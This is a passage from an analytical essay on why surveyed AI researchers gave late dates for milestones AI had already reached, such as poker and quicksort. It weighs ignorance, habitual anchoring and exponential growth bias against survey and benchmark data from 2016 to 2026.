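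AI Impacts invites people by publication venue, which it considers a strength because it avoids less transparent judgments about who is an expert. That makes sense for HLMI, since nobody has specialist knowledge of it, but it works less well for poker. The most prominent researchers also reply less often. Grace and colleagues found that people with at least 1,000 citations responded at only 69% of the base rate.

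If specialisation matters, researchers in the relevant subfield should give earlier dates for tasks AI can already do. The organisers asked respondents in both 2016 and 2023 which area of AI they had worked in longest, but nobody seems to have used the answers to test this. Poker would have too few specialists for such a test, but plenty of AI researchers work on vision, and their dates for image grouping could be compared with everyone else's. In the nearest published result, neither years in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. This is weak evidence about specialisation, since a person can know the record on every task in their subfield and have no idea when HLMI will arrive.

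### Beliefs checked against measurements

To find out whether people know what AI can do, researchers have to ask about systems that already exist and then measure them. Active Site's laboratory trial comes close, because forecasters predicted how much the models of summer 2025 would help novices in a trial that was already under way. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 27% of the novices with access to models would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while superforecasters said 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but nothing in these results suggests that knowing the laboratory work helped. Virologists know how hard the work is but don't necessarily know much about AI. AI researchers asked to forecast when AI will be able to write a history essay may not know how hard that task is.

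Forecasters made the opposite error on the written virology test. *AISN 52*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, reports that OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and that all but one of the leading models beat the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists. Most of the institute's respondents had expected AI to do this only after 2030.

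AI researchers have tended to think that outsiders are too impressed by AI. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers what people misunderstand about the field. Of the 74 who described a misunderstanding, ten mentioned overestimating the state of the art, and only two mentioned overestimating the distance to strong AI.

Ignorance doesn't have to make dates late, since a person with no information can guess too early or too late. Outdated information is more likely to make them late, because the best systems keep improving. Someone who last looked closely at chatbots in 2020, for example, would have underrated those of 2022. So ignorance can explain the late dates only if researchers' knowledge of other subfields is several years old. That seems plausible for people who learned about those subfields as students and then specialised, but it is a guess.

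### How long news of a result takes to spread

A company knows what its newest model can do before outsiders do, which is a serious problem for survey questions about feasibility. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month that year's ESPAI closed, and released it the following March.

Even after a model is released, people may not know it has an ability until someone tests for it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says its testers had not expected to find that models had begun to surpass virologists a year earlier. Forecasters who gave late dates for the virology milestone could not have looked up this result, because it did not exist yet.

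Neither delay explains the poker date. Brown and Sandholm published their results in *Science* in July 2019, newspapers covered them, and respondents had three years to hear about them. Codex had been public for about a year when respondents dated quicksort. If researchers didn't know about these systems, the cause was inattention much more than publication delays.

### Forecasts before and after o3

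*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that shows how a single piece of news can affect forecasts. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. The survey drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, while the survey was open.

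One benchmark was FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score when the survey opened was 2%. The organisers took o3's score to be 24%, already above the median forecast earlier respondents had given for the end of the following year.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives only approximate medians. Before the o3 announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the final result of 40.7%, and afterwards it was about 10% above. These must be percentage points, because a forecast 30% smaller than 40.7% would be about 28%, and o3 would not have exceeded it. The median was therefore around 10% before the announcement and around 50% after it.

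The error shrank from about 30 points to about 10 and changed direction, which is roughly what the ignorance explanation predicts. But the early respondents knew the public record. The organisers had told them the figure was 2%, which was correct as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew. They were wrong about a model that OpenAI had probably already built when some of them filled in the form.

Respondents also expected larger gains after the announcement. Early respondents expected a gain of about eight points over the coming year, and later ones expected about 26 points on top of o3's score. The announcement raised the record by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40, so respondents seem to have concluded that AI was improving faster as well as being further along. Part of the overshoot may come from the 24% baseline, which rested on OpenAI's own testing. The highest score that Epoch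 AI measured for o3 was closer to 18.7%.

Different people answered in the two periods, so the 40-point difference doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. Excitement about o3 may have drawn in people who already expected rapid progress, and respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 gave higher FrontierMath forecasts. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference, because AI Digest recruited from much the same audience throughout.

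### Surveys that supply the current record

AI Digest gave respondents the best score known for each benchmark, so its results also show how people forecast when they don't have to remember that score.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's reference solution | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
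| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are much more accurate than ESPAI's dates for poker or quicksort. Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it. The FrontierMath median is nearly perfect partly by luck, because some forecasts were far too low and others were somewhat too high.

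The baselines do not explain all of this. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, so its respondents probably followed AI news closely. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the 2023 ESPAI respondents put it in 2047. AI Digest's questions were also easier, because they asked for a percentage only one year ahead rather than the year when AI would "play poker well enough".

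The worst benchmark forecast, for Cybench, shows how hard it can be to know the current record. The organisers, whose job was to look up the best score, told respondents it was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the baseline respondents were given. Adding 27 points to the correct baseline would have made it 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI suggests other causes too, including that some respondents expected companies to keep quiet about a dangerous ability.

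A wrong baseline mattered less for company revenue, where most of the error came from underestimating growth. Respondents saw a combined annualised revenue figure of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on old numbers, and forecast $16 billion for the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from a corrected baseline of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

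A baseline can also go out of date while a survey is running. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, though the institute doesn't say whether respondents saw it. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR must have tested the model before publishing, so some respondents were probably forecasting a level for December that a model had already reached.

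Forecasters tend to stay close to the true result once they learn it. After the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat in 2026 would find. The median forecast for novices with access to models was 7%, just above the 5.2% they had learned about, although their original forecast for the 2025 trial had been 27%. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may have made their forecasts more alike.

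This makes the outdated notes in ESPAI look more harmful. Six of the 32 tasks repeated in 2022 and 2023 have such a note. In the fixed-probabilities answers that Grace and colleagues compared, the forecast wait shrank between the rounds by an average of 0.7 years for those six tasks and 1.9 years for the other 26. The notes may have kept the forecasts from shortening as much. But four of the six tasks involve games or robots, where progress was less visible that year than in language, and that could also explain the difference.

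No respondent in these surveys was told that AI had already reached a milestone and then asked to date it. AI Impacts could do this by adding one sentence about Pluribus to the poker question for a random half of those who receive it. The organisers already test their questions by asking people to think aloud while answering, and a few dozen such interviews about poker would show whether respondents have heard of Pluribus.

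### Systems that nobody had seen

The main difficulty for this explanation is that respondents in 2022 dated the five tasks that ChatGPT later met at least as late as the tasks AI had already achieved. If dates were late because respondents had missed the news about Pluribus and Codex, forecasts for the already-achieved tasks should have had an extra error that forecasts for the ChatGPT tasks lacked.

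Defenders of the explanation can reply that most of what went into ChatGPT was already public. OpenAI had introduced InstructGPT, a closely related model trained in a similar way to follow instructions, in January 2022, and developers could pay to use it. On 11 June, the day before ESPAI opened, the *Washington Post* reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Most researchers thought he was wrong, but the published conversations were strikingly fluent. Someone who followed language models could reasonably have expected them to answer factual questions well in a year or two, while a researcher working on robot arms might not have known about these developments.

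This is a fair reply, but it changes the explanation. Respondents would be missing evidence from which they still had to draw the right conclusion, rather than a result that settles the question, and well-informed people often fail to draw the right conclusion. AI Digest's early respondents had the correct public record for FrontierMath. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an earlier model of the same kind as o3, that September, so they could use that too. Their median forecast was still about 30 points too low.

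Ignorance also doesn't explain the length of the wait. The 2016 respondents expected AI to win at poker by 2019. A researcher who shared that expectation and then heard nothing more might reasonably have concluded by 2022 that it hadn't happened, because they would have heard about a famous victory. That explains why researchers would give an answer above zero, but not why the wait they gave was two years longer than in 2016.

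## The view that experts anchor on a habitual distance

A researcher who doesn't know how well AI plays poker still has to give a number of years. Alexander suggests that respondents judge how hard a task sounds and give the usual estimate for tasks of that difficulty. In his account, easy-sounding tasks get about three years, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about 50, no matter when the survey is taken. Someone who sees poker as a five-year problem would answer 2021 in a 2016 survey and 2027 in a 2022 survey.

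If this is right, respondents could have done well in 2016 and badly in 2022 without changing their method. Suppose that respondents in year $Y$ say a task is $d$ years away, and AI does it in year $T$. Their error in years is

$$e = Y + d - T$$

If $d$ stays the same, the forecast date minus the actual date grows by one year for each year later that experts are asked. With a habitual distance of six years, respondents in 2016 say 2022 and respondents in 2022 say 2028. If AI does the task in 2023, the first forecast is one year early and the second is five years late. The 2016 group looks skilled only because AI happened to do the task about six years after their survey.

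Alexander also thinks forecasters choose a moderate wait to show support for the people working on a problem without looking naive. This motive is probably weaker in ESPAI than in an interview, since respondents answer in private and AI Impacts releases the answers without names. But respondents may still choose a number because it sounds reasonable to them, even if nobody else will know who wrote it.

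### Where a customary number could come from

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an easily available number on an estimate. In one of the best-known experiments, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

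They also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. This is closer to what may happen in ESPAI, because the students produced the anchor themselves. A researcher might start from "about five years" and adjust for what she knows about poker, which may be very little.

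There is good evidence that respondents favour round numbers. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 tasks had a median wait of exactly ten years in 2016, and 16 had a median wait of exactly five years in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern in individual answers to a late-2019 survey of AI researchers. Its quartiles imply that at least five of the 19 people who dated human-level translation wrote exactly five years, and at least five of the 19 who dated laundry folding wrote exactly ten. For HLMI in 2023, Adamczewski lists median waits of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

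People round when they are unsure, which doesn't by itself make dates late but does suggest that the numbers are vague. In 2016, the median forecast for a Top 40 song was ten years away, but Levermore points out that the fixed-years group gave it a median chance of only 27.5% by then, so "ten years" seems to have meant something like "not soon".

The years printed in the questionnaire are a less likely anchor. Only respondents in the fixed-years half saw them, and Alexander's medians appear to come from the other half. The printed years may still have affected the combined forecasts. Zhang and colleagues, who call them "year anchors", replaced 10, 20 and 50 years with 1, 5 and 10 in their milestone questions. The combined date for beating professional testers at all Atari games then moved from late 2033 to 2024. The median in the half that saw no printed years moved much less, from 2026 to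 about the end of 2023, as one would expect if the shorter printed years made the other half's answers earlier. But for proving publishable theorems, the half without printed years moved more than the combined forecast did, so the evidence is mixed.

Respondents don't seem to have anchored on earlier published forecasts either. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported an HLMI date of 2059, and a year later a new group of researchers said 2047. Anyone who remembered the 2016 poker forecast would have expected AI to win by about 2020, so anchoring on it would have made the 2022 answers earlier.

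### Whether the date or the distance stays fixed

Alexander tested his explanation by comparing the 50% dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates should stay the same if respondents hold to a calendar date, and move six years later if they hold to a fixed number of years ahead.

The median shift across the 32 tasks was three years later, which Alexander describes as about halfway between the two. The mean was only about one year later, because three tasks moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems (29 years), matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition (24 years) and writing a bestselling novel (14 years). Without those three, the mean is 3.3 years later.

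However, few tasks moved by about three years. Eight moved later by exactly one year, each because the median wait fell from ten years to five. Another five moved later by exactly six years because the wait stayed at five or ten. The halfway result is therefore largely due to median waits jumping from one round number to another.

The tables also contradict part of Alexander's account. He says respondents used the same three classes in 2022 as in 2016, but the longest median wait in 2022 was 15 years, so the 50-year class disappeared. The typical wait halved from ten years to five. The wait shrank for 25 tasks, stayed the same for five, and grew only for poker and the Go task.

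A habit shows up more clearly if the tasks are grouped by how far away they seemed in 2016:

| Median wait in 2016 | Tasks | Average wait in 2016 | Average wait in 2022 | Average change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5.5 years | 8 | 4.5 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years later |
| 6 to 10 years | 20 | 9.3 years | 6.2 years | 2.8 years later |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 33.8 years | 10 years | 17.8 years earlier |

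Tasks that seemed close in 2016 seemed about as close in 2022, as Alexander's explanation predicts, but tasks that had seemed far away in 2016 seemed much closer.

Chance probably accounts for some of this. According to Grace and colleagues, as few as 24 people dated a task in 2016, and only about half of them would have used the fixed-probabilities form. Some tasks will have been given short waits because of who happened to answer, and a new group would tend to give longer ones. The dates for the eight closest tasks also had to move later, since their 2016 dates had all passed by the summer of 2022. Even if every respondent had answered "already feasible", those dates would have moved 1.5 years later on average.

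The 2019 survey provides a partial check. Its respondents put six of the repeated tasks at most five years away: grouping images, translating, transcribing speech, reading text aloud, Angry Birds and Atari. The average of the median waits for these tasks was 4.0 years in 2019 and 4.2 years in 2022. Zhang and colleagues had asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which should come later than feasibility, so the wait might have grown more if the two surveys had asked identical questions. Chance could again be part of the reason, but it is striking that the expected wait was still about four years three years later.

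### The milestones that AI had already met

A receding date isn't always a mistake. Suppose that a researcher thinks a task is equally likely to fall in any given year, so that the probability of still waiting after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If $s$ years pass without success, the probability of waiting at least another $t$ years is

$$P(T > s + t \mid T > s) = \frac{e^{-\lambda (s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}} = e^{-\lambda t}$$

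This is the same as at the start, so she should forecast the same wait again. If she was also unsure how hard the task was, she should now forecast a longer one. For a task that AI still couldn't do in 2022, such as folding laundry, forecasting a constant distance may be sensible.

The 2016 respondents were usually more confident about the closest tasks than an exponential curve would imply. They gave the Angry Birds task an even chance of being achieved within four years and a 90% chance within about six, or by about 2022. An exponential curve that reaches 50% after four years takes 13 years to reach 90%.

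No such defence is available for the three milestones that AI had met before the 2022 survey.

| Milestone | Year AI met it | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2022 | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years later |
| Grouping unfamiliar images | 2021 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 4.5 years later |
| Simple Python code such as quicksort | 2021 | 10 years | 3 years | 1 year earlier |

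Image grouping is the milestone that best fits this habit. Three groups of researchers in a row predicted that AI would do it in three to five years, with a median of five years in the 2019 survey. AI did it between the last two surveys.

For poker, six of the eight years come from the passage of time and two from a longer wait. If experts always forecast the same distance ahead, that would explain the six years but not the other two, though a two-year difference between small groups could easily be chance. The starting point is also uncertain. Alexander gives 2019, the year of Pluribus's matches, but Zhang and colleagues got mid-2021 when they combined both halves of the 2016 answers by their own method.

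The quicksort forecasts are evidence against a fixed distance, because the median wait fell from ten years to three. Respondents had evidently learned that AI was getting better at writing code. Yet the median did not fall to zero, and three years is the wait that Alexander associates with easy tasks. Respondents may move a task into an easier class when they learn of progress, but still expect a wait for even the easiest tasks.

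Atari may be a fourth example, and a useful one because there is a forecast from shortly before AI reached the milestone. Zhang and colleagues count it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a system that beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games. Five or six months earlier, their respondents had given it a 50% chance of happening by 2024. In 2022, ESPAI's respondents put it five years away. However, Alexander lists it as unmet, and the standard set contains only 57 of the Atari games.

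### Platt's law and older predictions

People suspected AI forecasters of this habit long before ESPAI. Alexander cites "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge mentioned Platt's complaint about such claims in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so that his own date couldn't recede.

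In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. In 2016 Grace traced the second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error doesn't directly affect the clustering at 15 to 25 years, but it is a reason to be careful with the data.

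Selection bias is a bigger problem. Armstrong and Sotala worked mostly from public statements, and someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to announce it. Few people expect it next year, and those who do are soon proved wrong. Published predictions would therefore tend to bunch a few decades ahead even if no individual forecaster habitually chose that distance.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the claim that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks, but the polls they review don't support it very well. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists published in 1973, the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never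 would. A small group in 2011 gave a median of 2050, 39 years away. Müller and Bostrom's own 170 respondents, polled in 2012 and 2013, gave 2040, less than 30 years away.

These polls show that Platt's law fails as a general rule about experts. They can't be used to track how opinion changed, because the kinds of respondents and the definitions differed between polls.

### Asking the same researchers again

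The most direct way to test whether individuals keep placing a milestone the same number of years ahead is to ask the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 by writing to all 352 respondents from 2016. They could match 49 people's answers about HLMI across the two surveys. The date by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift of 14 years when only a little over three had passed.

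If these researchers had kept the same distance, their date would have moved to about 2065, so they seem to have become more pessimistic rather than just repeating themselves. But the change wasn't statistically significant, and the two forms of the question gave different results. Among the 27 people who stated a number of years, the median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date slightly earlier. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

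Zhang and colleagues also compared the panel's milestone forecasts. Respondents who gave their forecasts as a number of years predicted longer waits in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04), but the later survey asked when AI would publicly achieve each milestone, which could account for the increase. A broader test found no significant difference. The panel is too small to show whether experts kept predicting the same date or the same number of years ahead, since the two predictions would differ by only three years in 2019.

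The forecasts of researchers whom Zhang and colleagues first contacted in 2019 come closer to showing a habitual distance. They put human-level AI in 2060, while the same method applied to the 2016 answers gives 2058. The wait therefore barely changed, from 42 years to 41, even though the 2019 definition was easier to meet because it required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker.

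### The falling distance to HLMI

ESPAI's HLMI dates are the strongest evidence against a fixed distance. The first three dates below come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio.

| Round | 50% date for HLMI | Wait | Date if the wait had stayed at 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2068 |
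| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2069 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, as we would expect if respondents had a calendar date in mind. Over the next two survey rounds it moved 18 years earlier. By 2024 it was 27 years earlier than it would have been if respondents had kept placing HLMI the same number of years ahead.

The shorter tasks also broke the pattern after ChatGPT, since their dates moved earlier on average, not later.

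Habit may still determine short waits but not long ones. A wait of 45 years can fall to 30 or 20, but a wait of five years can't fall much before the respondent has to say that AI can already do the task. As with HLMI, waits fell for the four tasks that seemed 20 to 50 years away in 2016, by more than two-thirds on average.

Researchers also hear far more about HLMI than about poker, and after ChatGPT they had many occasions to reconsider when machines might match people at everything but hardly any to reconsider poker. The method of combining answers may also help explain why the HLMI dates moved more. HLMI dates from averaged curves move a little whenever anyone changes their answer, but medians like Alexander's can stay at exactly five years even if many individual answers change.

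If every change in the wait counts as a change of class, no result could prove the habit explanation wrong. One could explain the shorter wait for HLMI, for example, by saying that ChatGPT made HLMI sound easier, so respondents moved it to a class with a shorter wait. Under a testable version, waits would stay constant for tasks about which respondents have heard nothing new. Poker between 2022 and 2023 is a reasonable test, but the estimated change in its wait is too imprecise to show whether the wait stayed constant.

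Other groups don't clearly share one habitual distance. In 2025, experts and superforecasters both put the virology milestone about five years away. But in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, four years away, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037.

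A habitual answer is also useful only to someone who lacks a better one. A researcher who knows that Pluribus beat professionals, and thinks this settles the question, has no reason to fall back on "five years". Habit can explain why the median for poker was five years rather than two or twelve, but only if most respondents were unaware of that result or didn't think it met the milestone.

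## The view that experts are biased about the pace of progress

A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI is improving should usually be wrong in the same direction, whereas one who always says "five years" will be too early about some tasks and too late about others. A forecast of 2027 for something AI did in 2019 is too late. Optimism about AI, the bias people tend to suspect in technologists, should make forecasts too early.

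### Optimism

*An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* defines optimism bias in the usual way, as overestimating the likelihood of good outcomes and underestimating that of bad ones. A researcher with this bias who wanted AI to win at poker should have expected the win to come early and been quick to believe reports of it.

Optimism could still play a part if enthusiasm makes "a few years" the default answer for anything unsolved. An enthusiast might be unwilling to say that laundry folding is 30 years away, so she says five. That is optimistic if the task is hard and AI can't do it yet, but she would also say five, and be too late, if AI had already done it without her noticing. This would fit the many five-year medians in 2022. But her answer is too late because she believes the task is unsolved, and enthusiasm doesn't explain that belief. If anything, enthusiasts should hear about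 successes sooner than other people.

The evidence for optimism bias also mostly concerns people's own lives. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) found that people robustly revise their beliefs about their own risks more readily after good news than after bad. For risks in the general population, people's prior beliefs could account for the difference. The date when somebody else's program wins at poker is more like a population figure than a personal risk. Even optimism bias about personal risks is disputed. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* cites several experiments in which people overestimated the likelihood of negative events compared with neutral ones.

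AI researchers also may not regard fast progress as good news. Portfolio reports that the median respondent in the 2024 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Wishful thinking could lead researchers who fear such an outcome to forecast later dates.

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a better-known error about dates that Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. When Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students in the 1990s to predict when they would finish their theses, the students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. But people tend to overestimate how long someone else will take. ESPAI respondents are mostly outsiders to the projects they date, so if these findings apply to them at all, their dates would tend to be too late. The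 research concerns unfinished projects, though, so it doesn't explain why anyone would think a finished one was still under way.

### Pride and caution

Some people may want human abilities to remain special, and so doubt that machines are close to matching them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes people who deny that AI can do something and then, each time it succeeds, say that nobody ever denied it and name something else as the real test. He is commenting on public argument and doesn't measure how common this habit is.

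Pride of this kind should push back forecasts for novels and theorems more than forecasts for sorting lists. But the 2022 respondents gave dates that were too late for sorting lists and grouping pictures, which few people consider central to being human. They also gave much earlier dates for bestselling novels and publishable theorems than the 2016 respondents did.

Professional caution is more plausible. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. Among more recent predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses out of five settled. These include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks the most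 high-profile predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about experts in general. But people remember high-profile predictions, and a researcher who remembers these might add a few years to be safe.

The 2016 respondents also knew about most of this history, and their dates were not skewed late. Caution may have led to larger errors as AI improved faster, which would explain the late dates for tasks that ChatGPT went on to do. But it does not explain why anyone would give a future date for a result that had already appeared in *Science*.

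### Exponential growth bias

The opposite of optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate fast growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". When a quantity keeps doubling, people expect it to keep rising by a constant amount. Psychologists have documented this since the 1970s, even in people with advanced mathematical education, so AI researchers' training may not protect them from it.

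*Intuition and exponential growth* illustrates the bias with the legend of a ruler who agrees to pay the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The last square alone requires $2^{63}$ grains, or about nine quintillion.

The experiment most relevant to dating milestones that have already been achieved tested people's estimates of the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the two closest to the present, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

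The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that in 2018 the longest task AI can do takes a person two minutes, and that this length doubles every year. It is four minutes in 2019 and 32 minutes in 2022. A researcher who last checked in 2019 and assumes the length grows by two minutes a year will think it is ten minutes in 2022. She will expect AI to manage a 30-minute task in 2032, ten years away, although AI can already do it.

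If someone tells her in 2022 that the figure is 32 minutes, she will stop making that mistake, but she may still forecast badly. The figure rose by 16 minutes in the past year. If she expects it to rise by 16 minutes every year, she will predict that AI will reach eight-hour tasks in 28 years, whereas continued doubling would take about four.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, admits to a version of this second error in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had tended to treat a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, and hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be the same size as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

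Scores can't keep doubling, since they stop at 100%. A common way to allow for this is to measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, from 10% to 20% a step of 0.81, and from 10% to 12% a step of 0.20, so Todd's point still holds. AI scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, a step of about 3.5, and to 94% by September 2026, a step of about 3.2. At 2%, AI was already nearly a third of the way from 0.1% to 94% on this scale, though the score looked like almost nothing.

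### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that events the leaders predicted in six months took six to 18 months.

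Todd's own record was mixed. He was more bullish than most when he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, but AI reached 94% on FrontierMath more than three years before he expected a score of about that level. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

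*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast that was too fast. It described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Scott Alexander, who graded the ESPAI forecasts, co-wrote it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities forecast in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change expected to take a year takes about 18 months. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%.

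| Forecaster and measure | Forecast | Result | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
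| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: a company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 | Too fast |

*AI 2027* is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems. Its authors have said that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so events should happen later than in a scenario built around that year more often than not. The measured pace also depends on the grading method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think that is a worse measure.

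### The time horizon forecasts

METR's time horizon is one of the few measures of AI ability that has no upper limit, which makes it useful for testing how people extrapolate growth. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long a task takes a person, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve gives a success rate of 80%. It measures task difficulty by human working time, but the model may finish much faster.

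By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey closed, METR had already measured a time horizon within half an hour of every group's median forecast for the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra similarly writes on Planned Obsolescence that by early March, her January forecast of the 50% horizon for the year already looked too conservative.

At least for 2026, the experts' median forecast is consistent with exponential growth at the historical rate, so they don't seem to have assumed linear growth. Going from 1.5 hours in April to their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That is roughly the long-run rate METR had published in 2025, although METR's rate was for the 50% horizon. The experts' mistake was to miss that growth had sped up. Todd gives the same reason for his early errors. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024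 would last, and often forecast something halfway between it and the slower long-run trend.

The longer-range answers look more like exponential growth bias. Starting from the experts' 3.4 hours, doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, and adding the same number of hours each month would reach it in autumn 2028. The median expert expected eight hours only in 2030, later than even linear growth implies. Superforecasters said 2028, about where a straight line through their own forecasts would put it. Medians from two questions may not describe any one person's view, and some panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But it is hard to see how anyone who took the recent trend seriously could arrive at 2030 without expecting a large slowdown.

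### The Millennium Prize forecast

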